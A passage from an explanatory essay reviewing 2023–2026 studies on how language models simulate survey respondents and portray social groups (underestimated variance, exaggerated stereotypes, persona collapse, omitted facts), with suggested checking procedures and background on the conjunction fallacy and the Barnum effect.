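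In Singapore, the main problem was that the simulated answers varied too little. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, gave GPT-5.4 descriptions of 2,012 real survey respondents, each covering 14 traits, and had it answer 27 questions on immigration and ethics as each of them. ("Silicon sampling" means using simulated respondents in place of people.) The model's averages were off by about 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate error, but the standard deviation of its answers was only about 24% as large as in the real answers.

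On eight of the 27 questions, every simulated Singaporean gave the same answer. For example, all of them rated benefit fraud 1 on a scale from 1 to 10, meaning "never justifiable". The real respondents averaged 2.51, with a standard deviation of 2.20.

Models can also understate the differences between whole societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, who had judged 150 scenarios such as laughing or reading a newspaper in a particular setting. Four leading models estimated each society's average rating, and their estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real averages did. For a typical scenario, the correlation between estimated and real averages across societies was only 0.23 to 0.33, so the models were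 often wrong about which societies were stricter.

### Variance between groups and within them

Much of this conflict disappears when we separate the variance between groups from the variance within them. The share of variance that group membership explains is the variance between groups divided by the total variance, so it can rise because the groups move apart or because the members of each group become more alike.

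| | Variance between groups | Variance within groups | Share explained by membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Model with less variety within groups | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Model with half the gaps and much less variety | 0.025 | 0.05 | 33% |

In the second row, every group's average is right, yet membership explains five times as much of the variance as it does in the survey. In the third row, the averages are only half as far apart as in the survey, which divides the variance between groups by four, yet membership still explains more than three times the real share. A model can therefore understate the differences between groups while overstating how much membership explains.

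Reduced variety within groups could account for the entire result on gender roles. For political views to explain 60% to 69% of the variance with the group averages unchanged, the variance within groups would have to fall from 0.9 to about 0.05 to 0.07. The overall standard deviation would then be about 40% of the real one. Lam and colleagues measured an even larger loss of variety, though with a different model and different questions.

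Asking a model for its best guess about each person can cause such a loss. A forecaster who knew the survey of the invented district perfectly and had to predict one voter's answer at a time would guess "hardly any" for every rural voter and "only some" for every urban voter, because those are the most common answers in each group. In these predictions, group membership explains 100% of the variation instead of 2%, the gap between the means is 1.00 instead of 0.20, and the standard deviation of all the answers is 0.50 instead of 0.71. The forecaster has no false beliefs about either group, but the predictions exaggerate the difference between them and lack variety.

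Chen and colleagues asked the models for single answers in one version of their test. In another, they asked for the probability of each answer, and political views and other traits still explained too much of the models' answers, so best guesses can't be the whole explanation. Some of the gaps between groups were also far too large. On whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real respondents with different levels of education differ by less than 5 points, while the gap in Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers was 74 points.

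The smaller excesses in this study are less certain because it used only about 100 simulated respondents for each question. If that many people in seven political categories answered at random, politics would still appear to explain about 6% of the variation. This matters little for a figure of 67%, but the typical excess on the American questions was only 3 to 10 percentage points.

The choice of groups and topics probably also matters. The most extreme exaggerations involved political labels, which people write about constantly. Da Silva and colleagues used groups without political labels, and the models without extra training always understated the differences between those groups on happiness and political ideology. Eriksson and colleagues found that models distinguished societies best on kissing and flirting, and poorly on talking and reading a newspaper. They suggest that people may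 write more openly about differences over vulgar behaviour. Models may therefore exaggerate on subjects where a stereotype is well known and give a bland average on subjects people rarely mention, though this is a guess from a few studies.

### A kernel of truth

When a model does misstate a group's average, the error often starts from a real difference. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of red hair, which about 10% of people of Irish descent have, compared with less than 2% of people worldwide. Red hair therefore helps distinguish people of Irish descent from others, even though about nine in ten of them don't have it. People tend to overestimate how common such distinctive traits are.

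The economist Pedro Bordalo and his colleagues put this "kernel of truth" into a formula in 2016. With the terms rearranged, it is

> believed mean = real mean + γ × (real mean − other group's real mean)

The number γ (gamma) measures the exaggeration. The belief is accurate when γ is 0 and off by the full gap between the groups when γ is 1. A positive γ makes the believed mean too high for the higher group and too low for the lower group. If γ is the same for both groups, the believed gap is 1 + 2γ times the real one.

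Suppose the supporters of two parties average 3.0 and 4.5 on a seven-point question. If γ is 0.5, the believed averages are 4.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 5.25 for the higher party and 3.0 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 for the lower one. The gap doubles from 1.5 to 3.0.

Jeoung and colleagues estimated γ for ten questions from an American election survey. The last column applies each estimate to the higher party in the invented example.

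| Who made the guess | Average γ | Believed mean (real mean 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Human respondents | 0.44 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 5.8 |
| GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 7.0 |

All of these models are old, and γ varied a great deal from question to question. The survey's real means also come from Democrats and Republicans stating their own positions, while the people and models making guesses placed the Democratic or Republican Party. A party's platform can be more extreme than its voters, so some of what was measured as exaggeration may be an accurate view of the party. But this affects the human guesses too, and the models' γ was still higher than theirs.

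A reader can calculate γ for a single claim. If a chatbot puts rural voters' average confidence in banks at 1.40 and the real mean is 1.70, the claim is 0.30 too low. The real rural mean is 0.20 below the urban one, so γ is 0.30/0.20, or 1.5. The result is unreliable when the real gap is small. The formula also can't explain a claimed difference between groups that don't actually differ, because it predicts no exaggeration where there is no gap.

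Warning a model about exaggeration can reduce it. Jeoung and colleagues used a separate measure that compares how distinctive a model makes a group's most typical answer with how common that answer actually is. On the election questions, GPT-4's score fell from 115 to 27 when the prompt began with an explanation of the tendency to exaggerate, and to 33 when the prompt included a request for reasons. The warning didn't help every model and raised Llama 3 8B's score.

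### Changing the group's name

The swap test used earlier, which changed Ms Pell's job to scaffolder, also works for groups. The reader asks the model what percentage of a group would give each answer, asks again with only the group's name changed, and compares the change with the gap between the two groups in the survey. In the invented district, the share with hardly any confidence in banks should fall by 15 points when "rural" becomes "urban". A fall of 2 points would mean the description fits either group about equally well, and a fall of 60 would mean the model is exaggerating the difference.

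The test needs a control, because answers also change for irrelevant reasons. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the possible answers, about 10% of two Claude models' answers to the American questions changed, compared with 1% to 3% when the same prompt was repeated. A reader should therefore repeat each request several times and also try a change that ought to make no difference.

It can also be informative to ask a model for ratings without naming a society. When Eriksson and colleagues did this, three of the four models gave ratings closer to their own estimates for the United States than to those for any other society. The fourth model's ratings were second closest to its estimates for the United States. A model's account of "people" in general may thus be its account of Americans.

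In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) combined a swap test with an analysis of the internal activity of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The study covered 169 groups, each defined by two traits, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, and took their real answers from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. For each pair of groups, Robbani measured how much their real answers differed and how much the model's internal activity differed when it processed a prompt naming each group. The two measures had a correlation of up to 0.63 at the best locations in the model, after a correction for having searched more than a thousand locations, so the internal activity reflected many of the real similarities and differences between groups. The match was strongest for groups defined by age and party or by education and income, and weakest for those defined by race and religion.

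Robbani replaced the entire identity in the prompt and measured how much closer the model's predicted answers came to those of the newly named group. The average improvement was about 0.004, against a total error of about 0.37, so the swap corrected less than 2% of the error. In one example, the real gap between people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 was 11 points, but the model predicted a gap of 1.7 points. A version of the model trained to follow instructions did only a little better, correcting 3.9% of the error.

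Robbani also trained a simple program to predict each group's answers directly from the model's internal activity. For groups defined by age and party, the program's error was 0.211, compared with 0.300 for the model's own answers. Ignoring the group's identity and using the average of the other groups' real answers to the same question was again more accurate, with an error of 0.133.

Mistral-7B is much weaker than current models, and Robbani measured its answers from the probabilities of the option letters rather than from written replies. The newer models that Chen and colleagues tested reacted too strongly to political labels, so models don't always ignore a group's name. But Robbani's study does show that even when researchers find knowledge of a group inside a model, the model may not use it to describe the group.

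### The case for simulated respondents

Despite these failures, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that simulation's problems are tractable and its potential benefits large, since surveys are expensive and often miss people who are hard to reach. Their best evidence on averages is a study of 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. They report that GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in the average effects, after an adjustment for measurement error. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026.

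This success is compatible with the failures above. A model can predict an average effect, such as how much a message changes average support for a policy, without capturing how much opinions vary or which groups differ.

Anthis and colleagues also recognise that models often portray groups as distinct from one another and each group as uniform. They partly blame prompts such as "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man", which may lead a model to draw on writing about ethnicity and not only on writing by such men. They recommend giving the model much richer material, such as long interviews, which in one study reduced the differences in accuracy between demographic groups. They also suggest asking the model to make predictions as an expert instead of playing a role.

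For now, they endorse only cautious use in pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false alarms. For someone deciding whether to believe an account of a group, avoiding false alarms matters more. If a pilot study wrongly suggests a political divide over banks, the result is a dull survey question, but a reader who believes in the divide may act on it.

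### Matching totals without matching people

Even if a simulated survey gets the percentages right for every question, its respondents may be unlike any real people. Suppose that half of a town's 100 residents go to church every week and consider religion very important, and the other half do neither. Shuffling the answers to the second question among the residents leaves both totals at 50%. But it creates about 25 weekly churchgoers who don't consider religion very important and about 25 people who consider it very important but don't go every week, though the town has no residents of either kind.

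Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested how well simulated people cover a real population, using 100 questions from each of two surveys of Americans. They treated each person's complete set of answers as a point and measured the distance from each real respondent to the nearest simulated one. They then compared the 95th percentile of these distances with the 95th percentile of the distances from each real respondent to the nearest other real one. A score of 1 on this comparison means that the simulated people cover the population as well as another sample of real people would.

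| | World Values Survey | American election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Real percentages plus links between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Real percentages, each answer drawn independently | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

Drawing every answer independently is a statistical version of the shuffle, and all six models did worse than this method in the main test. Correcting the models' percentages to match the real ones made them better than independent drawing, but still worse than the method that includes links between questions. Both statistical methods had access to the real respondents' answers, so they are reference points, not fair competitors. The test shows that correct totals leave much of the population's structure undetermined. An account may be right that a group is 50% religious and 50% opposed to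 some policy and still be wrong about whether these are the same people.

Correct totals don't require simulated people. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), Alexander Doudkin of Minds AI Labs compared panels of up to 500 simulated respondents with a direct question about what percentage of the population would choose each answer. Estimates from the direct question had an average error of 6.3 percentage points, compared with 12.4 for the panels, and were more accurate in all nine comparisons.

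The panels did badly partly because they left out uncommon answers. Across the surveys in the main analysis, 66 of the 128 available options received no simulated responses, counting each option once for every model tested. With two of five models, no simulated American had visited an emergency room, although 22% of real respondents had. Having each simulated person give a probability for every option removed these gaps and lowered the average error to 5.3 points, but this method did better than the direct question in only four of the nine comparisons.

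A reader who wants a model's estimate of a group's views should ask for percentages rather than ask the model to simulate individual members, though the percentages still need supporting evidence.

### Groups that no survey covers

Surveys rarely cover groups as small as municipal archivists, and a model is a poor substitute. Doudkin tested the simulated panels and the direct question on three narrow demographic groups, whose figures he had calculated from unpublished breakdowns of a national survey. Neither method was more accurate than using the national figures for each group, which were off by 7 points on average.

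For such a group, the best starting point is a survey of the larger population that contains it. If 40% of office workers preferred paper to screens, 40% would be a reasonable first estimate for archivists. But that figure would not support the claim that archivists prefer paper, or that they like it more than other office workers do.

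## Written portraits of groups and of their typical members

Even a good survey of municipal archivists would settle only part of what a chatbot writes about them. Suppose a user asks for a day in the life of a typical archivist and gets this:

> Edith arrives early because she loves the silence of the stacks. She spends the morning repairing a medieval deed and the afternoon helping a retired teacher trace his ancestors. She distrusts computers, and she is always a little sorry to go home.

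Edith doesn't exist, so there are no facts about her to check. But readers will treat her as information about archivists, and may conclude that archivists work alone, mostly with very old documents, and dislike technology. A survey could test whether most archivists repair documents in a typical week, but it wouldn't show which tasks belong in a three-sentence portrait, or whether archivists would recognise themselves in it. The best evidence on those points is what archivists write about their own work and how they react to the portrait.

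### Members, outsiders and models

A portrait misportrays a group if it shows the group as outsiders imagine it rather than as its members describe it. It flattens the group if it makes members seem more alike than they are. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested four models from 2023 for both faults, using texts from 3,200 people in the United States.

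The study covered 16 identities, including Black women, baby boomers and people with impaired vision. Members answered questions as themselves, outsiders answered as they imagined a member would, and the models were told to answer from the perspective of a member living in America. One question asked what it is like to be such a person in American society today. Others asked for political opinions or judgments, such as whether a message was offensive.

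The researchers removed identity words such as "woman" from the answers and turned each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. For each of the model's texts, they then found the closest text by a member and the closest by an outsider. They counted it as misportrayal if the outsiders' texts were closer on average. Five other measures compared the texts in other ways, such as by shared words. With four models and six measures, each question gave 24 comparisons per identity. The table shows in how many of these the models were significantly closer to the outsiders.

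| Identity | What life is like (one question) | Political opinions (two questions) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

On political opinions, the models also resembled outsiders in just over half of the comparisons for women and for Generation Z. The effect did not appear in the judgment tasks.

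When asked to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to fully see images of crowds at the border. A sighted person imagining blindness might think of that first, but a blind person with views on immigration has little reason to mention it. Wang and colleagues attribute such answers to the training text, which rarely comes with information about who wrote it. When a web page mentions somebody's blindness or race, the writer may well be someone outside that group. White Americans, for instance, seldom mention their own race, so text about whiteness may often come from other people.

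The misportrayal result needs some caution because the texts by group members and by outsiders often didn't differ significantly. When the two sets are nearly the same, it means little that a model's text is closer to one of them. The difference between the sets was clearest for Black people and Black women.

The evidence that models flatten groups is stronger. All four models gave less varied answers than the groups' members did, on every question and by nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers on a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three points. When writing as non-binary people, the models repeatedly mentioned how hard it is to have one's pronouns ignored, whereas one real participant described using both "he" and "they".

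Two remedies helped a little. Giving the model a name such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man", usually brought its answers closer to those of Black participants, though names helped less with White identities. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, made GPT-4's wording as varied as people's only when its text was nonsense, and even then its meanings varied less than people's.

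### An early test for caricature

Collecting texts from group members takes time and money. An earlier method, *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023), needs only the model's own output. It tests whether a portrait differs from a default one, and then whether the portrait exaggerates the traits that distinguish the group.

For the first question, the researchers had GPT-4 write comments on a topic as a member of a group and as an unspecified "person". They trained a simple program to tell the two sets apart and tested it on comments it hadn't seen. An accuracy of 50% would mean the program couldn't tell the group's comments from those of the unspecified person. Real groups do differ on some topics, so high accuracy isn't a fault in itself.

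The second question is whether a comment is about the topic or mostly about the group. The method compares it with two reference points, the default person's comments on the topic and the group member's comments when the prompt gives no topic:

> exaggeration = (s − s_topic) / (s_group − s_topic)

Here s measures how far the text leans towards words typical of the group and away from words typical of the topic. Suppose the default person's comments on computers score 0.1, a group member's comments with no set topic score 0.5, and the member's comments on computers score 0.4. The exaggeration is (0.4 − 0.1)/(0.5 − 0.1), or 0.75, so the member's comments on computers are mostly about being a member of the group.

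In simulated interviews, the program distinguished every group from the default person more than 95% of the time. In simulated forum comments, exaggeration was highest for non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. It was also higher on broad, uncontroversial topics such as health than on specific ones. When the topic was computers and electronics, simulated non-binary people wrote about identity and activism, while the default person wrote about electronics. Asking for an archivist's views on storing old emails should therefore produce less caricature than asking for a description of the archivist's typical day.

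A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes. Cheng and colleagues found that simulated women scored low even though their comments were full of domestic tasks, with one comment describing how much easier a new vacuum cleaner had made cleaning. The method also treats the default person as neutral, although earlier research had found that models' defaults lean Western, white and male.

### What happens when the description gets longer

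Several studies from 2026 suggest that when a user finds a character like Edith too generic, adding a home town, a degree, a hobby and a political party to the prompt often fails to produce a more distinct person.

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, measured the distance between a model's internal states as it answered questions as different personas. In a large Qwen model, the average distance was 14.38 for personas with only an age and a gender. It was 5.90 for those with the richest descriptions, although one would expect more details to push the personas apart. Neither the length of the prompts nor their wording fully explained the drop.

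Internal distances don't necessarily show up in the text, but the same researchers also tested predictions. Models playing potential customers predicted whether marketing messages would get a strong or a weak response. Models given personas with only an age and a gender were right 61.8% of the time on average, compared with 50.7% for those given detailed customer profiles defined by experts. Neither figure is high for a question with two possible answers, but the extra detail didn't help.

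When a prompt lists many attributes, the portrait may leave some of them out. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight models wrote self-introductions for 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each. On average, 89% of the introductions mentioned the persona's gender and 86% the country, but only 30% mentioned age and 23% social class. Not all of these omissions are errors, since real people seldom mention their social class either, and the study had no human introductions for comparison.

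The models also answered a personality questionnaire that 2,058 real Americans had answered. The simulated people mostly bunched together in a way the real ones didn't, a failure Xiao and colleagues call persona collapse. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely helped. Models that followed their instructions closely instead exaggerated the differences between personas. A persona described as highly extraverted scored above one described as introverted, but the average gap across the five traits was more than six standard deviations. In research on human personality, a gap of two is already considered huge. The study included no leading commercial models such as GPT or Claude.

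Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked whether a model that simulates Black Republicans uses both their race and their party. A model makes characteristic errors about Black respondents and different ones about Republicans. If it used both attributes, its errors about Black Republicans should resemble the two sets of errors added together, because the real opinions of such combined groups were close to the sum of their parts.

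In 75% to 82% of cases, depending on the model, one set of errors was a better match than the sum of the two. Because chance affects this comparison, the researchers worked out that GPT-4o-mini's figure would have been about 40% if it had combined the two facts perfectly and about 84% if it had always dropped one. Its actual figure was 78%. With three facts, the full sum was the best match in no more than 10% of cases. Instructions to consider both identities or to reason step by step didn't help the two models that received them.

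The demographic fact that remained was only slightly more likely than chance to be the one that mattered more to real opinions. Race and religion, the strongest influences on real answers, dropped out too often, and gender stayed in too often. These results are about survey answers, so applying them to prose is an extrapolation. If it holds, a portrait of a Catholic farmer may mention Catholicism but otherwise describe only a farmer.

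In the same study, the simulated answers within each group were more spread out than the real ones, which complicates the idea of flattening. The form of the request may explain why this differs from the 2023 results. Rennard and Xypolopoulos mainly asked each model to divide 1,000 imaginary people among the possible answers. That encourages the model to put some people in every category, while a request for one typical person encourages it to give the most typical answer every time.

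Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, raise the more basic objection that fixed traits are a poor description of anybody. They cite decades of research in which behaviour varied more between situations than between people. In one of their examples, a resident ignores a flood warning texted by the city but leaves at once when a neighbour knocks. A reader told that this resident "distrusts authorities" would expect no warning to work.

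They prove, under two assumptions, that no fixed persona, however detailed, can reproduce how a particular person responds to different situations. The proof depends heavily on those assumptions, since a profile could in principle record how someone behaves at work and at home. Their alternative, in which each situation activates one of a person's several identities, came closer to real people in some tests but did not reproduce the main finding of the survey they tried to replicate. Their work is useful to a reader mainly for raising the question of when a trait applies. For example, Edith may love silence while cataloguing and still enjoy a noisy school visit.

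### Group differences that don't exist

A stereotype often exaggerates a real difference. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, studied a case where the groups hardly differed. They showed people inkblots and abstract paintings and asked them to name three objects, three concepts and a feeling that each picture brought to mind. Other participants, as well as GPT-4o mini and a small Llama model, predicted how two contrasting groups, such as morning people and night people, would respond.

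The researchers then gave each list of words to a model and asked which of the two groups it came from. An accuracy near 50% means that the groups' answers are indistinguishable. These are the results with GPT-4o mini as the judge:

| Groups | People's own answers | People's predictions | GPT-4o mini's predictions | Llama's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and Democrats | 49% | 65% | 90% | 79% |
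| Men and women | 54% | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| Extroverts and introverts | 60% | 77% | 99.9% | 97% |
| City and country people | 51% | 75% | 95% | 95% |
| Morning and night people | 52% | 78% | 97% | 86% |

Real Republicans and Democrats saw much the same things in an inkblot. People asked to predict their answers expected a moderate difference, partly because the instructions falsely claimed that research had found one. Language models predicted a sharp difference, and the words they produced had little in common with what real members of either group had written. Zhao and colleagues call this stereotype hallucination.

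The size of the gap between people and models is uncertain. Each model answered the same prompt dozens of times, which makes its answers more uniform than those of 300 different people. GPT-4o mini may also be especially good at recognising its own stereotypes. With Llama as the judge, accuracy for GPT-4o mini's predictions was lower but still between 71% and 99.6%. Both models are small by current standards.

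The researchers also gave GPT-4o mini one person's real answers to three pictures and asked it to predict that person's answers to a fourth. The predictions for different people were still more alike than the people's real answers. This matters for portraits of how a group sees something new. A model asked what archivists make of a new building, for example, will describe a characteristic reaction even if archivists react like everyone else.

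### Facts that the model confirms but leaves out

Models also omit facts about a group that they can state when asked. In *Knowing Is Not Telling*, Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026) studied nine peoples who live on both sides of China's southwestern border. The Wa, for example, live in China and Myanmar, and the Hani of China are closely related to the Akha of Thailand and other countries.

GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 11 open questions about each people, including one about its history, in English and in Chinese. In separate conversations, they answered a yes-or-no question about the cross-border link behind each open question. In one case, a model confirmed that Hani communities in China and Akha communities in Thailand share a culture, then denied any cross-border connection when writing about that culture. In another case, DeepSeek described the Wa at length in Chinese as one of China's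 ethnic minorities and never mentioned Myanmar.

About a third of the 396 answers reduced the people to one country in some way. The share ranged from 10.1% for GPT-5.1 in English to 62.6% for DeepSeek in Chinese. A judge model scored every answer from 4 to 12, with higher scores for those that described the people as a community that spans borders. The average was 8.50 when the model had answered the yes-or-no question correctly and 8.35 when it hadn't, a difference well within chance. Three other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed no significant difference either.

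Sun and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge isn't the main cause, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The yes-or-no questions were about documented links, so the right answer was presumably yes, and a model that tends to agree would pass with little knowledge. The Chinese names are also official categories of the Chinese state, so a question in Chinese may partly prompt an answer about China.

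Most sentences in the account of the Wa would pass a fact-check; the Wa do live in Yunnan, for example. To find omissions, a reader can list what a portrait might have left out and ask the model about each item directly in a new conversation. For Edith, the reader might ask whether archivists handle digital records and whether they answer requests from town officials. If the model answers yes to both, the reader can ask why neither is in her day. The answers still need to be checked against a source, but they point to possible omissions.

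### Checking a portrait against members' own texts

The evidence so far suggests a procedure for checking a portrait like Edith's.

1. Ask for ten portraits in separate conversations and list the traits and activities in each.
2. Find about ten texts in which members describe the same part of their lives, such as blog posts, interviews or work diaries. Make sure that the writers are members, and look for different ages, places and kinds of employer.
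3. Count how many texts in each set contain each trait.
4. Compare the variety of the two sets.
5. Ask for a quotation or other source for every trait that remains.
6. Show the portrait to several members.

For archivists, the counts might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Trait or activity | Model's portraits (of 10) | Archivists' texts (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoys working in silence | 9 | 2 |
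| Repairs old documents | 8 | 1 |
| Helps with family history | 7 | 6 |
| Distrusts computers | 6 | 0 |
| Finds records for town officials | 1 | 8 |
| Manages digital files | 0 | 7 |

The family history row shows no problem, since a difference between 7 and 6 means nothing in samples this small. The silence and the repairs seem to come from an outsider's picture of the job, and the last two rows show what that picture leaves out. People who write about their work in public aren't a random sample, so the right-hand column can't replace a survey. If archivists enjoy writing about unusual finds more than about spreadsheets, their texts will overrepresent the finds too.

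A simple way to measure variety is to take two texts from the same set and divide the number of traits they share by the number of distinct traits across the two. If two portraits have four traits each and share three, there are five distinct traits and the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. If two archivists' texts have four traits each and share one, the similarity is 1/7, or about 0.14. Averaging the similarity over all pairs in each set gives one figure for the model and one for the members. Zhao and colleagues used the same calculation to compare the words that people and models associated with each picture.

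More variety isn't always better, because it can be random. In the self-introductions that Xiao and colleagues studied, MiniMax-M2-Her had the richest language, but its three attempts at one persona differed almost as much as its introductions for different personas. Its variety was therefore mostly random and reflected little of how the people differed. For this reason, it is worth checking whether the portraits vary in the same ways as the members' texts, for example between archivists in large cities and those who run a small archive alone.

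The fifth step is easier with a tool designed for it. *PersonaCite* (Truss, 2026) describes a simulated customer that a designer can interview. Before each answer, the system searches a collection of real customers' posts and other feedback. The answer may contain only claims that the retrieved material supports, with links to their sources, and must indicate when there is no supporting material. Truss also proposes a card for each persona, listing where the material came from, what period it covers, how many people and messages the persona is based on, and which topics have no evidence.

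Fourteen professionals who tried PersonaCite liked that it linked to its sources and marked questions it couldn't answer, but nobody has tested whether its answers are accurate. Some of the professionals also worried about telling one person's opinion from a general pattern, so each trait in a portrait needs a count of the people it describes as well as a quotation.

### When members disagree about the portrait

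Suppose ten archivists read about Edith, and four find her convincing while six find her absurd. Some disagreement is normal because members of a group differ, but an average of their verdicts would not show what they disagree about. Asking them about each trait separately is more informative.

The wording of the question also matters, because people describe their own lives more accurately than their group's. In the inkblot study, people's own answers barely differed between groups, but their predictions about the groups did. Zhao and colleagues also cite research in which Republicans and Democrats underestimated the variety of views within their own parties. It is therefore better to ask an archivist "Do you enjoy the silence?" than "Do archivists enjoy the silence?", because an archivist who answers the second question may be repeating the same stereotype as the model.

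Members of a group may not know every fact about it. Sun and colleagues first accepted either members or people trained in ethnology to score the portraits of border peoples. They began to require both membership and training after finding that members often knew their own local customs but not their people's links across the border. Each people had only one such reviewer, so the study can't show how much qualified members would disagree. For a portrait of archivists, a historian of the profession could check claims about how the job has changed, but archivists should check claims about what it is like.

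People close to a group can't always speak for its members. Wang and colleagues give the example of autism, where relatives and carers may press for medical treatment while autistic people prefer accommodations and less stigma. If a relative or carer disagrees with an autistic person about how that person experiences a noisy office, the autistic person's account should count for more. A relative may still be a good witness to events, such as how often the person left work early.

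The result can depend on who reviews the portrait. Archivists from national institutions might approve of a detail such as a medieval deed, while archivists from small towns might never have seen one. Reviewers should therefore differ in whatever the portrait could have left out, such as the size of their archive or, for a people like the Wa, the side of the border they live on. If four of ten archivists enjoy the silence and the other six spend their days on the telephone, the user can change "archivists love silence" to "some archivists love silence", or ask for a second portrait of an archivist who is always on the telephone.

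## Testing whether a vivid description fits its subject

An archivist can compare a portrait like Edith's with her own working day, but most readers have nothing to compare it with, so they are likely to judge it by how real the person seems. Details such as Edith's medieval deed and the mislabelled box in which Ms Pell supposedly found the town's charter make a person easy to picture, but how easily readers can picture someone is a poor guide to whether the description fits anyone.

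### Detail and probability

The chance that two claims are both true can't be higher than the chance that either one is true by itself:

> P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

The last factor is at most 1, so adding a detail can't raise the probability that the whole description is true. Ten independent details that are each 90% likely have only about a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of all being true. Details often depend on one another, though. If Ms Pell did find the charter, she was probably proud of it, so adding her pride to the description lowers the probability only a little.

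Extra detail can make a story feel more likely. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. People seem to judge by how closely each answer resembles the Linda they have in mind. Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, which would make their choice reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman also found that far fewer people made this kind of mistake when asked how many people out of a hundred fit each description.

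A reader can ask the question about Ms Pell the same way. Of a thousand municipal archivists who started in 2009, how many found a lost charter in a mislabelled box in 2014? If a tenth of them have ever found a lost charter, each of the seventeen years since 2009 is equally likely for the find, and a quarter of finds are in mislabelled boxes, the answer is between one and two.

Improbability alone isn't enough to reject the story, because almost any true event is improbable when described closely enough. The test is whether the details would still be there if the story were false. If a local newspaper had reported the find with the same date and the same box, most people would rightly believe it, because a reporter would have little reason to print those details unless somebody had supplied them.

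In 1981, Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye introduced the term "reality monitoring" for the way people tell memories of real events from memories of imagined ones. Memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the thinking that produced them, while memories of events a person experienced tend to contain more colours, sounds, places and times. Such detail is therefore evidence that a memory is real, but only weak evidence, because people can imagine vividly and add detail to a false story as they retell it.

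Sensory detail in a model's text isn't even weak evidence of a real memory. The training text contains many eyewitness recollections, and a model can imitate their detail without remembering anything. *Critical Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2025) describes text that a model has confabulated as richer in narrative and closer to human storytelling. If that holds generally, a vivid anecdote from a model is slight evidence that the model invented it.

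### The subject's approval

Asking people whether a description of them is right works well for facts, such as the year Ms Pell started her job, but badly for descriptions of character. The classic demonstration is *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, which the psychologist Bertram Forer published in 1949.

Forer gave the 39 students in his introductory class a personality test. A week later, each student received a personality sketch with his or her name on it. All the sketches contained the same 13 statements, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." Most of the statements came from a newsstand astrology book. Before learning that the sketches were identical, the students rated how well theirs revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 to 5. The average rating was 4.26, and 34 of the 39 students gave a 4 or 5.

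On average, they accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. For example, 38 of the 39 agreed that they were sometimes self-critical. That is true of nearly everyone, so it doesn't distinguish one student from another any more than having two eyes does. Statements that fit almost anyone are called Barnum statements, after the showman P. T. Barnum, and the Barnum effect is people's tendency to accept them as personal insights.

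The students were less careful in their overall ratings than in their answers about single statements. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the personality test a 4. Forer concluded that overall judgments are more misleading than judgments of each statement, so it is better to ask Ms Pell about each claim in her profile than to ask whether the whole profile fits her. It also helps to ask, for each claim she accepts, whether she would have accepted the opposite. "At times you are extroverted" and "at times you are introverted" are both true of most people, and Forer's sketch included both in one sentence.

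Some students later misremembered how highly they had rated the sketch. Three weeks after Forer revealed the trick, 32 of the students wrote down the ratings they remembered giving. Sixteen had given the sketch a perfect 5, but only eight remembered doing so.

A chatbot can produce the same effect from a few notes. In October 2024, many people were asking ChatGPT to tell them something about themselves that they might not know. In *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope*, Willison (2024) describes trying this when ChatGPT had stored little more about him than a list of his software projects. It replied that his tools were "both technically robust and unexpectedly resourceful". He could tell what the compliment was based on because he had read the stored notes. He concedes that such a prompt may help people think about themselves, provided they read the notes first.

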